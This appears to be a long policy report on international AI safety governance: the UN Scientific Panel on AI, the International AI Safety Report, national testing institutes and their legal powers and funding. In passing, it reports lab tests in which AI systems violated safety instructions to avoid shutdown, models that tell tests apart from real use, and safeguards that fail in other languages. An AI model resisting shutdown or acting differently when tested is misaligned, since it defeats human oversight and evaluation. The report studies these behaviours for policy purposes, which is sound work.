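| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments, line by line | The Panel |
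| Usual length of a cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss a finding later, because its own delegates have accepted the wording. Officials also learn the science during the negotiation. But any government can delay a sentence or bargain over it. At a session in Berlin in 2014, governments approving the summary on reducing emissions removed material that compared groups of countries by income, although the full report kept it. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

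The long cycle allows thorough review, but it would suit AI badly. Systems at the frontier when work on a report began would be obsolete by the time governments reached the summary. Even a shorter IPCC product, the special report on 1.5°C of warming, took nearly three years from the governments' request in December 2015 to their approval of its summary in October 2018.

The Panel avoids these delays and can publish a finding that a powerful government dislikes. However, no government has endorsed the text, so any government can say it never agreed. The Panel also has less time for outside review. Its thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to Oweke.

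Before the UN chose this design, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned against a similar one. It argued that a purely scientist-led process under the UN could dilute the content on risk and still fail to gain the legitimacy that the UN's universal membership can provide. It recommended that the UN instead produce broad reports over several years, deeply involving member states, while a separate body published annual assessments of the risks of advanced AI.

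The first part of this warning has not yet come true. The Panel's preliminary report discusses loss of control and catastrophic misuse at length, and some critics think it gives them too much space. The second part is harder to judge. The US vote shows that one essential government does not see the Panel as legitimate, but a plenary would not necessarily have helped. In January 2026 the US government announced it was withdrawing from the IPCC and IPBES, whose plenaries gave it a seat and a say over every line.

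### What the Panel has produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The UN had announced a full annual report for that date, but the Panel's members had been in office for less than five months. The United Nations (2026) now expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and the Panel plans to have it ready for the second Dialogue, in New York that May.

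Seven working groups wrote the report, on subjects from AI science to human rights and child safety. Bengio told the General Assembly that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, a smaller editorial group made urgent decisions between the weekly plenary meetings. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

The central finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to prevent a harm by the time they have firm evidence of it. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions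 to avoid being shut down.

The report also explains why many countries might want an international body to assess AI for them. By the estimates it cites, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The report calls the institutions that should provide independent assessments "embryonic". That description also fits the Panel, because it reviews other people's tests and cannot run its own.

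In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face incident, the Panel followed with a thematic brief on AI agents and how people could lose control of them. The examples of future briefs that Ressa gave the General Assembly in June included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not agents. The Panel could take up the subject without asking a plenary of governments to change its work programme.

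### Whether the Panel has shown its independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown how it secures its independence, so readers have to take it on trust (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They stress that they have no evidence of capture by companies or governments. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that had recommended creating the Panel, so the group is unlikely to oppose the idea.

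The easiest of their questions to answer are whether governments can filter the Panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC, and whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The resolution gives governments no right to approve a report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the report states that the Panel had full discretion over the content. But no procedural rule can stop governments from putting informal pressure on members or threatening to change the mandate in the 2027 review.

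The criticism of how the report handles disagreement within the Panel is stronger. The report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point, but readers cannot tell which points members disputed. Tucker and colleagues want the report to present competing views and the evidence for each.

The co-chairs had explained their approach to the General Assembly less than three weeks earlier, in response to questions from the European Union and others. Before publication, each member could approve the report or register a disagreement, which the Panel would have stated at the end. Bengio said that nobody registered a disagreement and nobody had a veto. Ressa admitted that consensus pulls a text towards the centre, and described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The rule protects a member who rejects a conclusion outright, but it gives readers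 little information about how close a decision was or which claims the members weakened to reach agreement.

On conflicts of interest, Ressa told the Assembly that members make continuing disclosures, that confidentiality arrangements apply and that the Panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents. Tucker and colleagues point out that the public cannot see the members' declarations. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The Panel could cite the IPCC to defend its secrecy, but it would need a comparable committee to be convincing.

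The researchers also question the Panel's evidence and priorities. The Panel's report warns that developers conduct many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. This is partly unavoidable because the mandate restricts the Panel to existing research, and companies produce much of the research on frontier models. The Panel could at least label such evidence and explain how it corrects for the source. The researchers also ask why catastrophic risks receive more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, a choice that matches the research interests of some prominent members. If the Panel published its method for selecting topics, readers could judge whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership.

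The Panel could adopt several of the proposed remedies on its own. It could publish its method for weighing evidence, release summaries of its meetings and show disagreements in the 2027 report. Member states and the UN secretariat would have to act to create a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with published declarations, and to separate the Panel structurally from its donors and from the UN office that supports it. The review of the Compact will give governments a chance to adopt these two proposals, but it will also reopen the question of how much control governments should have over the Panel.

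## Bodies that work without a multilateral mandate

No assembly of states had voted on the Safety Report, yet it had gone through two full editions by the time the UN Panel published its preliminary report. The Network also began without a treaty or a resolution. National institutes, each answering to a single government, do most of the testing of unreleased models.

### The International AI Safety Report

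The governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI. Britain sponsored the report and housed its secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI). In May 2024, the institute's *Fourth progress report* listed the interim version among the institute's publications. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, still describes the report as UK-funded (Finlay 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

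Other governments take part through an expert advisory panel. Each supporting government nominates a representative, and the EU, the OECD and the UN also have seats. Members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say over the content, so a government can object to a finding but cannot remove it. In this respect the Safety Report is closer to the UN Panel than to the IPCC.

The interim version came out six and a half months after the summit, whereas the UN took nearly 22 months to go from its advisory body's recommendation to the Panel's preliminary report. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from about 100 experts. It divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, and recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. When a yearly cycle proved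 too slow, the team added two short updates in October and November 2025, without needing a plenary's approval. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release testing less reliable.

Commissioning the report informally also made it easy for rival governments to join, because nominating an expert commits a state to very little. China and the United States both had representatives on the panel for the first edition. Governments can leave just as easily, and the United States did not back the second edition. The report was still published, but the lack of US backing weakened any claim that it represents the views of all the leading AI powers.

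Like the UN Panel, the Safety Report has no authority to demand anything from companies or governments. It depends on published research and on what companies choose to disclose. The Panel has a guaranteed audience at the UN, whereas the Safety Report has relied on the host of each AI summit to include it in the programme.

### How the Network was formed

The Network began with an annex to a summit declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The statement has no clause on legal status and does not name the Network's members, create a secretariat, provide a budget or set out how the group will make decisions.

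The agreement's wording is cautious throughout. The leaders "affirm", "acknowledge" and "intend", and they list steps that their cooperation "may include". One step is sharing information about models, including their capabilities and risks, "as appropriate", so an institute can withhold a worrying test result without breaking the agreement.

The Network had no rules on membership, so its founders chose members on political grounds. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya had not signed the statement, and it became the Network's only African member.

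According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the two US departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the United States became the first chair. In a joint statement quoted by TIME, the members described the Network as "a forum".

### Joint testing

The members had already run a pilot test by then, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the findings ahead of the meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to add claims not found in a document it was given. They ran the test partly to find out whether separate institutes would get comparable results from the same model.

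A second exercise, in early 2025, compared how well the safeguards of two models worked in ten languages. In the third, later that year, the institutes examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or assisted with fraud, and how to measure the agents' skill at cyberattacks.

These exercises helped improve methods. An agent that refuses a harmful request in English may accept it in another language, and an institute working alone could easily miss this. But the models in the first two exercises were already public, and anyone could download Llama, so the Network did not have to persuade a company to hand over an unreleased model or decide which members could see the results. National institutes handle those problems themselves, through agreements with individual companies.

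### A new name and a new coordinator

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025 and adopted the Network's present name, which leaves out the word "safety". Britain became Network Coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The AI Security Institute later said the Network was concentrating on the science behind AI evaluation.

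This explanation is plausible, since the joint exercises had mostly been about measurement. However, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) placed the decision in a wider trend. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the Trump administration had removed "Safety" from the American institute's name a few months later. A neutral name probably made it easier for the US government to stay in the network.

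In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten Network members as at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network appears to have no secretariat, so the coordinating institute has to supply the staff who organise its work.

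The members met in Seoul that month, having just completed their first guidance document on best practice. It is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and log what happened during a test. Evaluators don't have to follow it, but if enough of them do, results from different countries, such as Singapore and Canada, will be roughly comparable, which would be useful even without a treaty.

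### What the national institutes can compel

The Network's members have very different domestic powers. AISI is a directorate of a government department, according to its website, and no statute defines its tasks. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI would need legislation to require a company to share a model.

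In its reply to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the British government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models (Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). The plan still aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. By August 2026 the government had not announced mandatory testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

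The US centre is a division of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself require any company to submit a model.

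President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept US testing voluntary. It told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before sharing them with other trusted partners. It also ruled out using the framework to impose licences or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not check what companies had agreed to.

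Two members of the House introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the bill passed, the strongest testing power in the United States would belong to an intelligence agency, which may be less willing than a civilian centre to share its results abroad.

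The EU AI Office has much more power. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

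Even so, the Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Its duties on providers also apply only to models that reach the EU market, so they probably would not cover a model that a US company supplies only to American organisations, however dangerous it was.

South Korea has an intermediate arrangement. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute, and the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, now provides for it. The Act assigns the institute tasks such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods, but gives the power to compel companies to the science ministry. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks and report to the ministry, which can investigate suspected violations and order companies to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised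 a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. That amount is trivial for a large developer, so the correction order and the publicity around it matter more.

| Body | Domestic legal basis | Can it compel access to a model? | What can happen if a company refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Directorate of a government department, without its own statute | No | The institute goes without the model |
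| US centre (CAISSI) | Division of the Commerce Department; a bill to put it into law passed a House committee | No | Nothing under the voluntary framework |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | No, but the ministry can investigate | Corrective order from the ministry, then a small fine |

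In South Korea, the statute protects the institute's existence and tasks, while in the EU it also gives testers legal rights against companies.

### When governments change their minds

An administration can easily redirect an institute that has no statute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes how the Trump administration turned away from safety when it renamed the AI safety institute it had inherited from President Biden. NIST's consortium of companies and universities later dropped "safety" from its name too, and its new scope followed a White House plan to promote AI development.

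By November 2026 the centre's independence was also in doubt. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press story, added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If it also stops sharing methods with the Network, the other members will lose their partner in the country where most frontier developers are based, and they would have no legal ground for complaint. As late as July, however, the Network's guidance built on a document from NIST, the American standards agency where the centre began.

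The British institute has had a more stable history. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government that followed renamed it and continued its work. Political support can evidently survive an election without legislation. But AISI's value to other countries depends on its early access to models, and a foreign government turned out to have some influence over that access.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

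Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

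Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official justified the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies" (quoted in Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The news broke while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York proposing that AISI take a leading role in global AI safety.

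The official also claimed that the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model. But De Zoete wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both may be right, because AISI could have received Astra after an American review. The June executive order envisaged the US government going first and trusted partners afterwards.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. This is also the time between Politico's report and the first press report of the reversal, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

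When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that anyone reliant on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was confident about the latest generation of models but made no promises about the next.

The episode shows that a voluntary tester needs more than the company's consent. The developer's home government can ask for a delay, and a company that depends on that government's goodwill will probably agree. A British statute would help only partly. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if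 the US government objected, the developer might release the model elsewhere first.

### States outside the group

The Network has only ten members, so most of the world is outside it. It has no member from Latin America, and neither China nor India belongs to it, although both have set up AI safety institutes. States outside the Network can read its guidance and whatever the national institutes publish, but they have no right to see unpublished results, propose a test or ask for one in their own language. For these things, even members can rely only on each other's goodwill.

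Publishing everything would be unsafe. In an article for the Network, the Canadian institute argued for maximum transparency about methods but also for "selective disclosure", with evaluators withholding details that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, mount cyberattacks or defeat a model's safeguards. There is good reason for this secrecy, but it means a health ministry outside the group may never see the findings it would most need to prepare for an attack.

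Finlay proposes linking the national institutes to the UN Panel so that more countries can help define what evaluators measure and how. The benefit to governments outside the Network would depend on what the institutes agreed to share.

In a statement in early December 2026, Burnham said he was opening the capabilities and expertise of Britain's AISI to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). AISI is also to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. A small state might gain more from this offer in a year than from a decade of treaty negotiations, but the British government would still choose whom to help and with what, and could end the offer at any time.

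### Speed, skill and trust

Defenders of the voluntary bodies cite their achievements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. Sharing this software already gives them some of the comparability that the Network is trying to achieve through guidance, without any state having to ratify an agreement.

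Technical skill is a large part of the argument. When AISI published its first review of frontier AI trends, Narayan praised it for building scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact" (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Legal powers can't replace this capability, because an inspector with a right of entry but little experience of finding a model's hidden abilities might certify a dangerous system as safe.

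Some defenders even argue that legal powers would do harm. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended making AISI an independent body but warned that turning it into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Companies may well be more open with testers who cannot fine them. De Zoete likewise attributed AISI's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers.

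Trust of this kind did not help much in September, when the obstacle was the US government. It also leaves companies free to decide how much to show and whether to act on what the testers find. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that voluntary testing did not provide proper assurance and that AISI needed statutory powers. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public testers disagree about safety.

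To address the concern about trust, the committee would keep AISI as a technical adviser and create a separate regulator with the power to demand independent verification, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. South Korea already divides the work between its institute and its ministry in roughly this way. The separation may be less clear in practice, because developers will know that the regulator could use whatever they show the adviser as evidence.

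## How legal basis affects funding

The legal basis of an international AI safety body largely determines which funders are obliged to pay and which it can only ask to contribute. Parliament could give a new British AI regulator both its powers and a reliable budget, but an international body has no legislature to fund it and cannot tax anyone, so it depends on states, donors or companies for all its money.

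### Who has to pay

In practice, only a treaty can oblige states to fund a body every year. Either the body's own founding treaty requires members to share its costs, or an organisation that already has such a treaty funds the body from its budget. The UN General Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides it among the members under Article 17 of the UN Charter. The Assembly can usually create a panel by simple majority, but budget decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast.

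A state may have to pay even for work it opposes. In the early 1960s, France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they objected to. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that these costs were expenses of the UN, which the General Assembly could divide among all members. By the same reasoning, if an AI panel's costs were in the regular budget, the Assembly could charge the United States a share of them even though the United States had voted against the panel's members.

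A mandate does not itself provide funding. UN officials can spend only what the General Assembly has appropriated or what donors have given for a purpose. If a resolution assigns a task without addressing funding, the secretariat has to take staff and money from other work or look for donors.

Almost any body can receive voluntary contributions, but it needs legal personality or a host to hold the money. Large organisations usually keep donations in a trust fund, an account reserved for a stated purpose. The UN's standard charge for running one is 13% of what the fund spends on activities, so a gift of $1 million pays for about $885,000 of activities. The Network cannot hold money itself, so a foundation that wanted to support it would have to make the grant to a member institute.

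A host government can spend its own money without an international agreement, which is why national budgets paid for the first AI safety bodies. The money can arrive within months of a political decision. Other countries have no say over how much the host government provides or for how long.

An international body can collect fees from companies only if a law obliges them to pay or it sells a service they want. The World Intellectual Property Organization earns about 95% of its income from fees, mainly for handling international patent and trademark applications. Companies pay these because they want the protection. An AI body might similarly sell evaluations, but the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to buy them.

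The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills are a closer model for a compulsory levy. Under a 1992 treaty, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must pay a fund directly, in proportion to the amount. Governments report how much each company received. An AI treaty could charge developers according to the computing power they use for training, although this would be harder for governments to measure than oil in a port.

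A regulator with the power to charge fees can still have them annulled if it uses the wrong legal form. The EU charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court kept the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

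### What the largest payer controls

An organisation with assessed contributions calculates each member's bill with a simple formula:

payment = annual budget × the state's share on the scale

The UN scale for 2025 to 2027 is based mainly on national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries. No state pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%. The United States pays the maximum, followed by China at about 20%, Japan at 6.9% and Germany at 5.7%.

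If states founded an AI agency with an annual budget of $200 million and adopted this scale, the United States would owe $44 million a year, China about $40 million and the United Kingdom about $8 million. The smallest payers would owe $2,000 each.

If the United States withheld its payment, the agency would have $156 million. The other members would not automatically owe more, so the agency would have to cut its spending by 22%, use its reserves or ask for donations. The United States' arrears to the agency would grow by $44 million a year. Under a rule like Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues, in this case $88 million. A government could therefore withhold a full year's payment without losing its vote, and after that pay just enough to stay below the limit.

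If the United States had never joined, the agency would divide the whole $200 million among the other members, and China's bill would rise to about $51 million. If the agency kept the 22% ceiling, China would pay $44 million and the remaining members would cover the difference, which would raise Britain's bill from $8 million to almost $11 million. These are small sums for rich states. The larger problem would be political, since China would be the biggest contributor to an agency that was supposed to inspect both American and Chinese developers.

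In a very similar case, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, and laws from the 1990s required the US government to stop paying its dues, which were 22% of the agency's budget. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes. The United States lost its vote in 2013 but remained a member until the end of 2018. Its legal duty to pay had no practical effect because domestic law forbade payment.

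The UN as a whole is now short of cash for related reasons. Unpaid contributions to its regular budget reached a record of nearly $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, and the United States owed most of it. The Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 to about $3.45 billion. In January Guterres warned member states that the organisation could run out of cash by July.

The UN's rules made the shortage worse. When it spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference to its members, even if the only reason was that some of them had not paid. By July the UN was trying out a rule under which it returns unspent money only if it has received the cash, as Guterres explained when he presented the Panel's report at a UN briefing.

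### A panel "within existing resources"

The General Assembly created the UN Panel in the middle of this crisis and gave it no new money. Resolution 79/325 asks the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on capabilities across the UN system. Negotiators often use such language to avoid budget disputes. Here, the wording may have made it easier for the United States to let the resolution pass without a vote.

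When Guterres presented his list of Panel members on 4 February 2026, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of the South African Broadcasting Corporation quoted the clause to him. According to the United Nations transcript, Bryce-Pease said that "there are no resources" and asked how a system with no money would support the Panel. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding because the purpose was of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues and change the financial rules.

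Bryce-Pease asked Guterres why he was confident that the United States would pay. Guterres said it was not a question of confidence: "Obligations are obligations." This was legally correct but did not answer the question. Even if every state had paid in full, the resolution would not have given the Panel its own budget.

The Panel borrows its staff from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's digital office. This spreads the cost but exposes the Panel to budget cuts at those organisations. The United States, which provides about 8% of UNESCO's budget, is due to leave the agency again at the end of December 2026. If UNESCO had to choose between its own programmes and the staff it lends, the Panel would have no legal claim to keep those staff.

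The Panel's members cost the UN comparatively little because they are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN official's briefing. But their meetings cost money, and although the Panel has a multilateral mandate, its co-chair, Bengio, asked member states in June to continue funding its retreats, according to UN Transcripts. He told the General Assembly that the retreat in Madrid had been an "unequivocal success" and that more would be vital.

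The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes a page of its preliminary report to its donors and secretariat. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In July, Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who questioned the Panel's independence, pointed out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from support in kind.

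A list of names arguably makes the contributions public, as the resolution expects, but readers can learn little from it about the Panel's finances. If one donor provided four-fifths of the money, losing that donor could stop the work. The Panel would be much safer with four equal donors. Spain may have paid for the Madrid retreat or contributed something else. Governments can't judge whether the Panel needs more money without knowing what it already receives and spends.

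Guterres has been much more specific about money to help developing countries use AI. In a speech published by the Daily Tribune (2026), he called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to provide them with skills, data and affordable computing power. He said that the General Assembly had encouraged the idea and that the target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Three billion dollars would finance the hypothetical agency for 15 years. But because the fund is meant to help countries use AI, the Panel and the institutes that test frontier models might receive nothing even if donors filled it. The Assembly's encouragement also doesn't oblige anyone to contribute.

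### Donors and conflicts of interest

On 25 September 2026 the British news site Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) identifies the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The initial report was more awkward because the Panel had released its brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident only days before.

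The United Nations' general defence is that members disclose their interests and that the secretariat does not direct the science. These rules deal mainly with the members. People who read the declarations would learn if a scientist owned shares in an AI company, but the rules don't determine whose money the Panel may accept.

A donor can be tied to an AI company in several ways. A donor that owns shares gains if the company's value rises, so it could profit from a mild assessment. A foundation that once gave a grant to a non-profit laboratory may have no financial stake, though it may still hold strong views about which risks deserve attention. The UN could help readers judge the difference by publishing what each donor gave and what interests it holds in AI companies.

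Some members' jobs also create a potential conflict of interest. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, and notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Excluding such people would deprive the Panel of knowledge that few academics have. The Panel could instead require them to recuse themselves from decisions about their employers and publish each recusal.

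No public evidence so far shows that a donor changed a finding. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident was hardly favourable to OpenAI, since it treated the breach as a sign that people could lose control of AI agents. But *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief presents the incident mainly as a failure of the model's alignment and pays too little attention to the company's oversight and liability. It also repeats the critics' complaint about the Panel's "structural opacity". Outsiders have no good way to tell whether donors influenced the brief's emphasis, which is damaging even if the members have behaved impeccably.

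The UN could copy a rule from WHO's 2016 framework for dealing with companies, foundations and other non-state actors. The rule bars WHO from accepting money from a company with a direct commercial interest in the outcome of the project it would fund. Applied to the Panel, it would rule out a gift from an AI developer towards an assessment of the developer's own models. The rule would be harder to apply to a foundation whose endowment includes shares in many technology companies.

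Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no government pays for a particular output, such as a brief it likes. A large donor could still threaten to leave the pool, and the Panel would know which findings might annoy that donor. Tucker and colleagues also see a contradiction in the Panel warning about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies while its current donors are three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

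Assessed contributions would reduce individual donors' influence over the Panel's findings, but every member state would have a say over its budget, including states that want it to avoid certain subjects. A compulsory fee on AI companies might be better in one respect, because a company that owes the money by law can't threaten to withdraw it. But the rate would need to be fixed in advance, or the Panel would have to negotiate it with the companies it assesses.

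### How comparable bodies pay their way

| Body | Main source of money | Approximate size | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Assessed contributions, plus donations for certain programmes | Regular budget of more than €400 million a year | A large member that withholds its dues |
| WHO | Mostly voluntary contributions | $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together | Donors, when a grant ends; members, by leaving |
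| IPCC | Voluntary trust fund | About 10 million Swiss francs a year | Any donor |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government budget | About £66 million a year | British ministers and Parliament |
| UN Panel | Borrowed UN staff and four named donors | No figures in its preliminary report | Donors and the lending agencies |

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, comes closest to the hypothetical AI agency. Its statute obliges members to share the costs, on a scale derived from the UN's, and the United States pays around a quarter. Inspectors therefore don't have to raise money from the states they inspect. But most members have resisted increases in the regular budget for decades. When the agency took on monitoring the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, it estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year and at first relied on donations to cover it, even though its members had approved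 the work.

WHO also has a treaty and assessed contributions, but the contributions have covered less than a fifth of its income in recent years. Donors provide most of the rest and often specify which disease or country their money must go to. In 2022 members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030 or 2031. In 2025 they approved a 20% increase but cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

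That cut followed the decision of the United States, long WHO's largest donor, to leave. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, with some American dues still unpaid, and WHO planned to shed more than a fifth of its staff. WHO's founding treaty did not prevent the loss, but the assessed part of the budget was easier to restore than the voluntary part, because the remaining members could vote to raise their dues, while replacing voluntary funding depended on finding new donors.

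The IPCC manages with a very small budget because it does not pay its authors. Its trust fund pays mainly for the secretariat, meetings and travel for experts from developing countries. Individual governments finance the technical units that support each working group. In early 2025, before the United States announced it was leaving the IPCC, NASA ended the contract that staffed the unit for the report on reducing emissions. The UN Panel is similarly vulnerable because its secretariat is borrowed.

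The IPCC was one of 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system, that President Trump ordered the US government to leave in January 2026. Withdrawing from a UN body can mean only that American officials stop attending and the government stops making donations. The United States still legally owes its full share of the UN's regular budget and may not deduct the cost of the parts it dislikes. But Congress has deducted the cost of certain UN programmes for decades, so inclusion in the regular budget protects a body less in practice than it should under the Charter.

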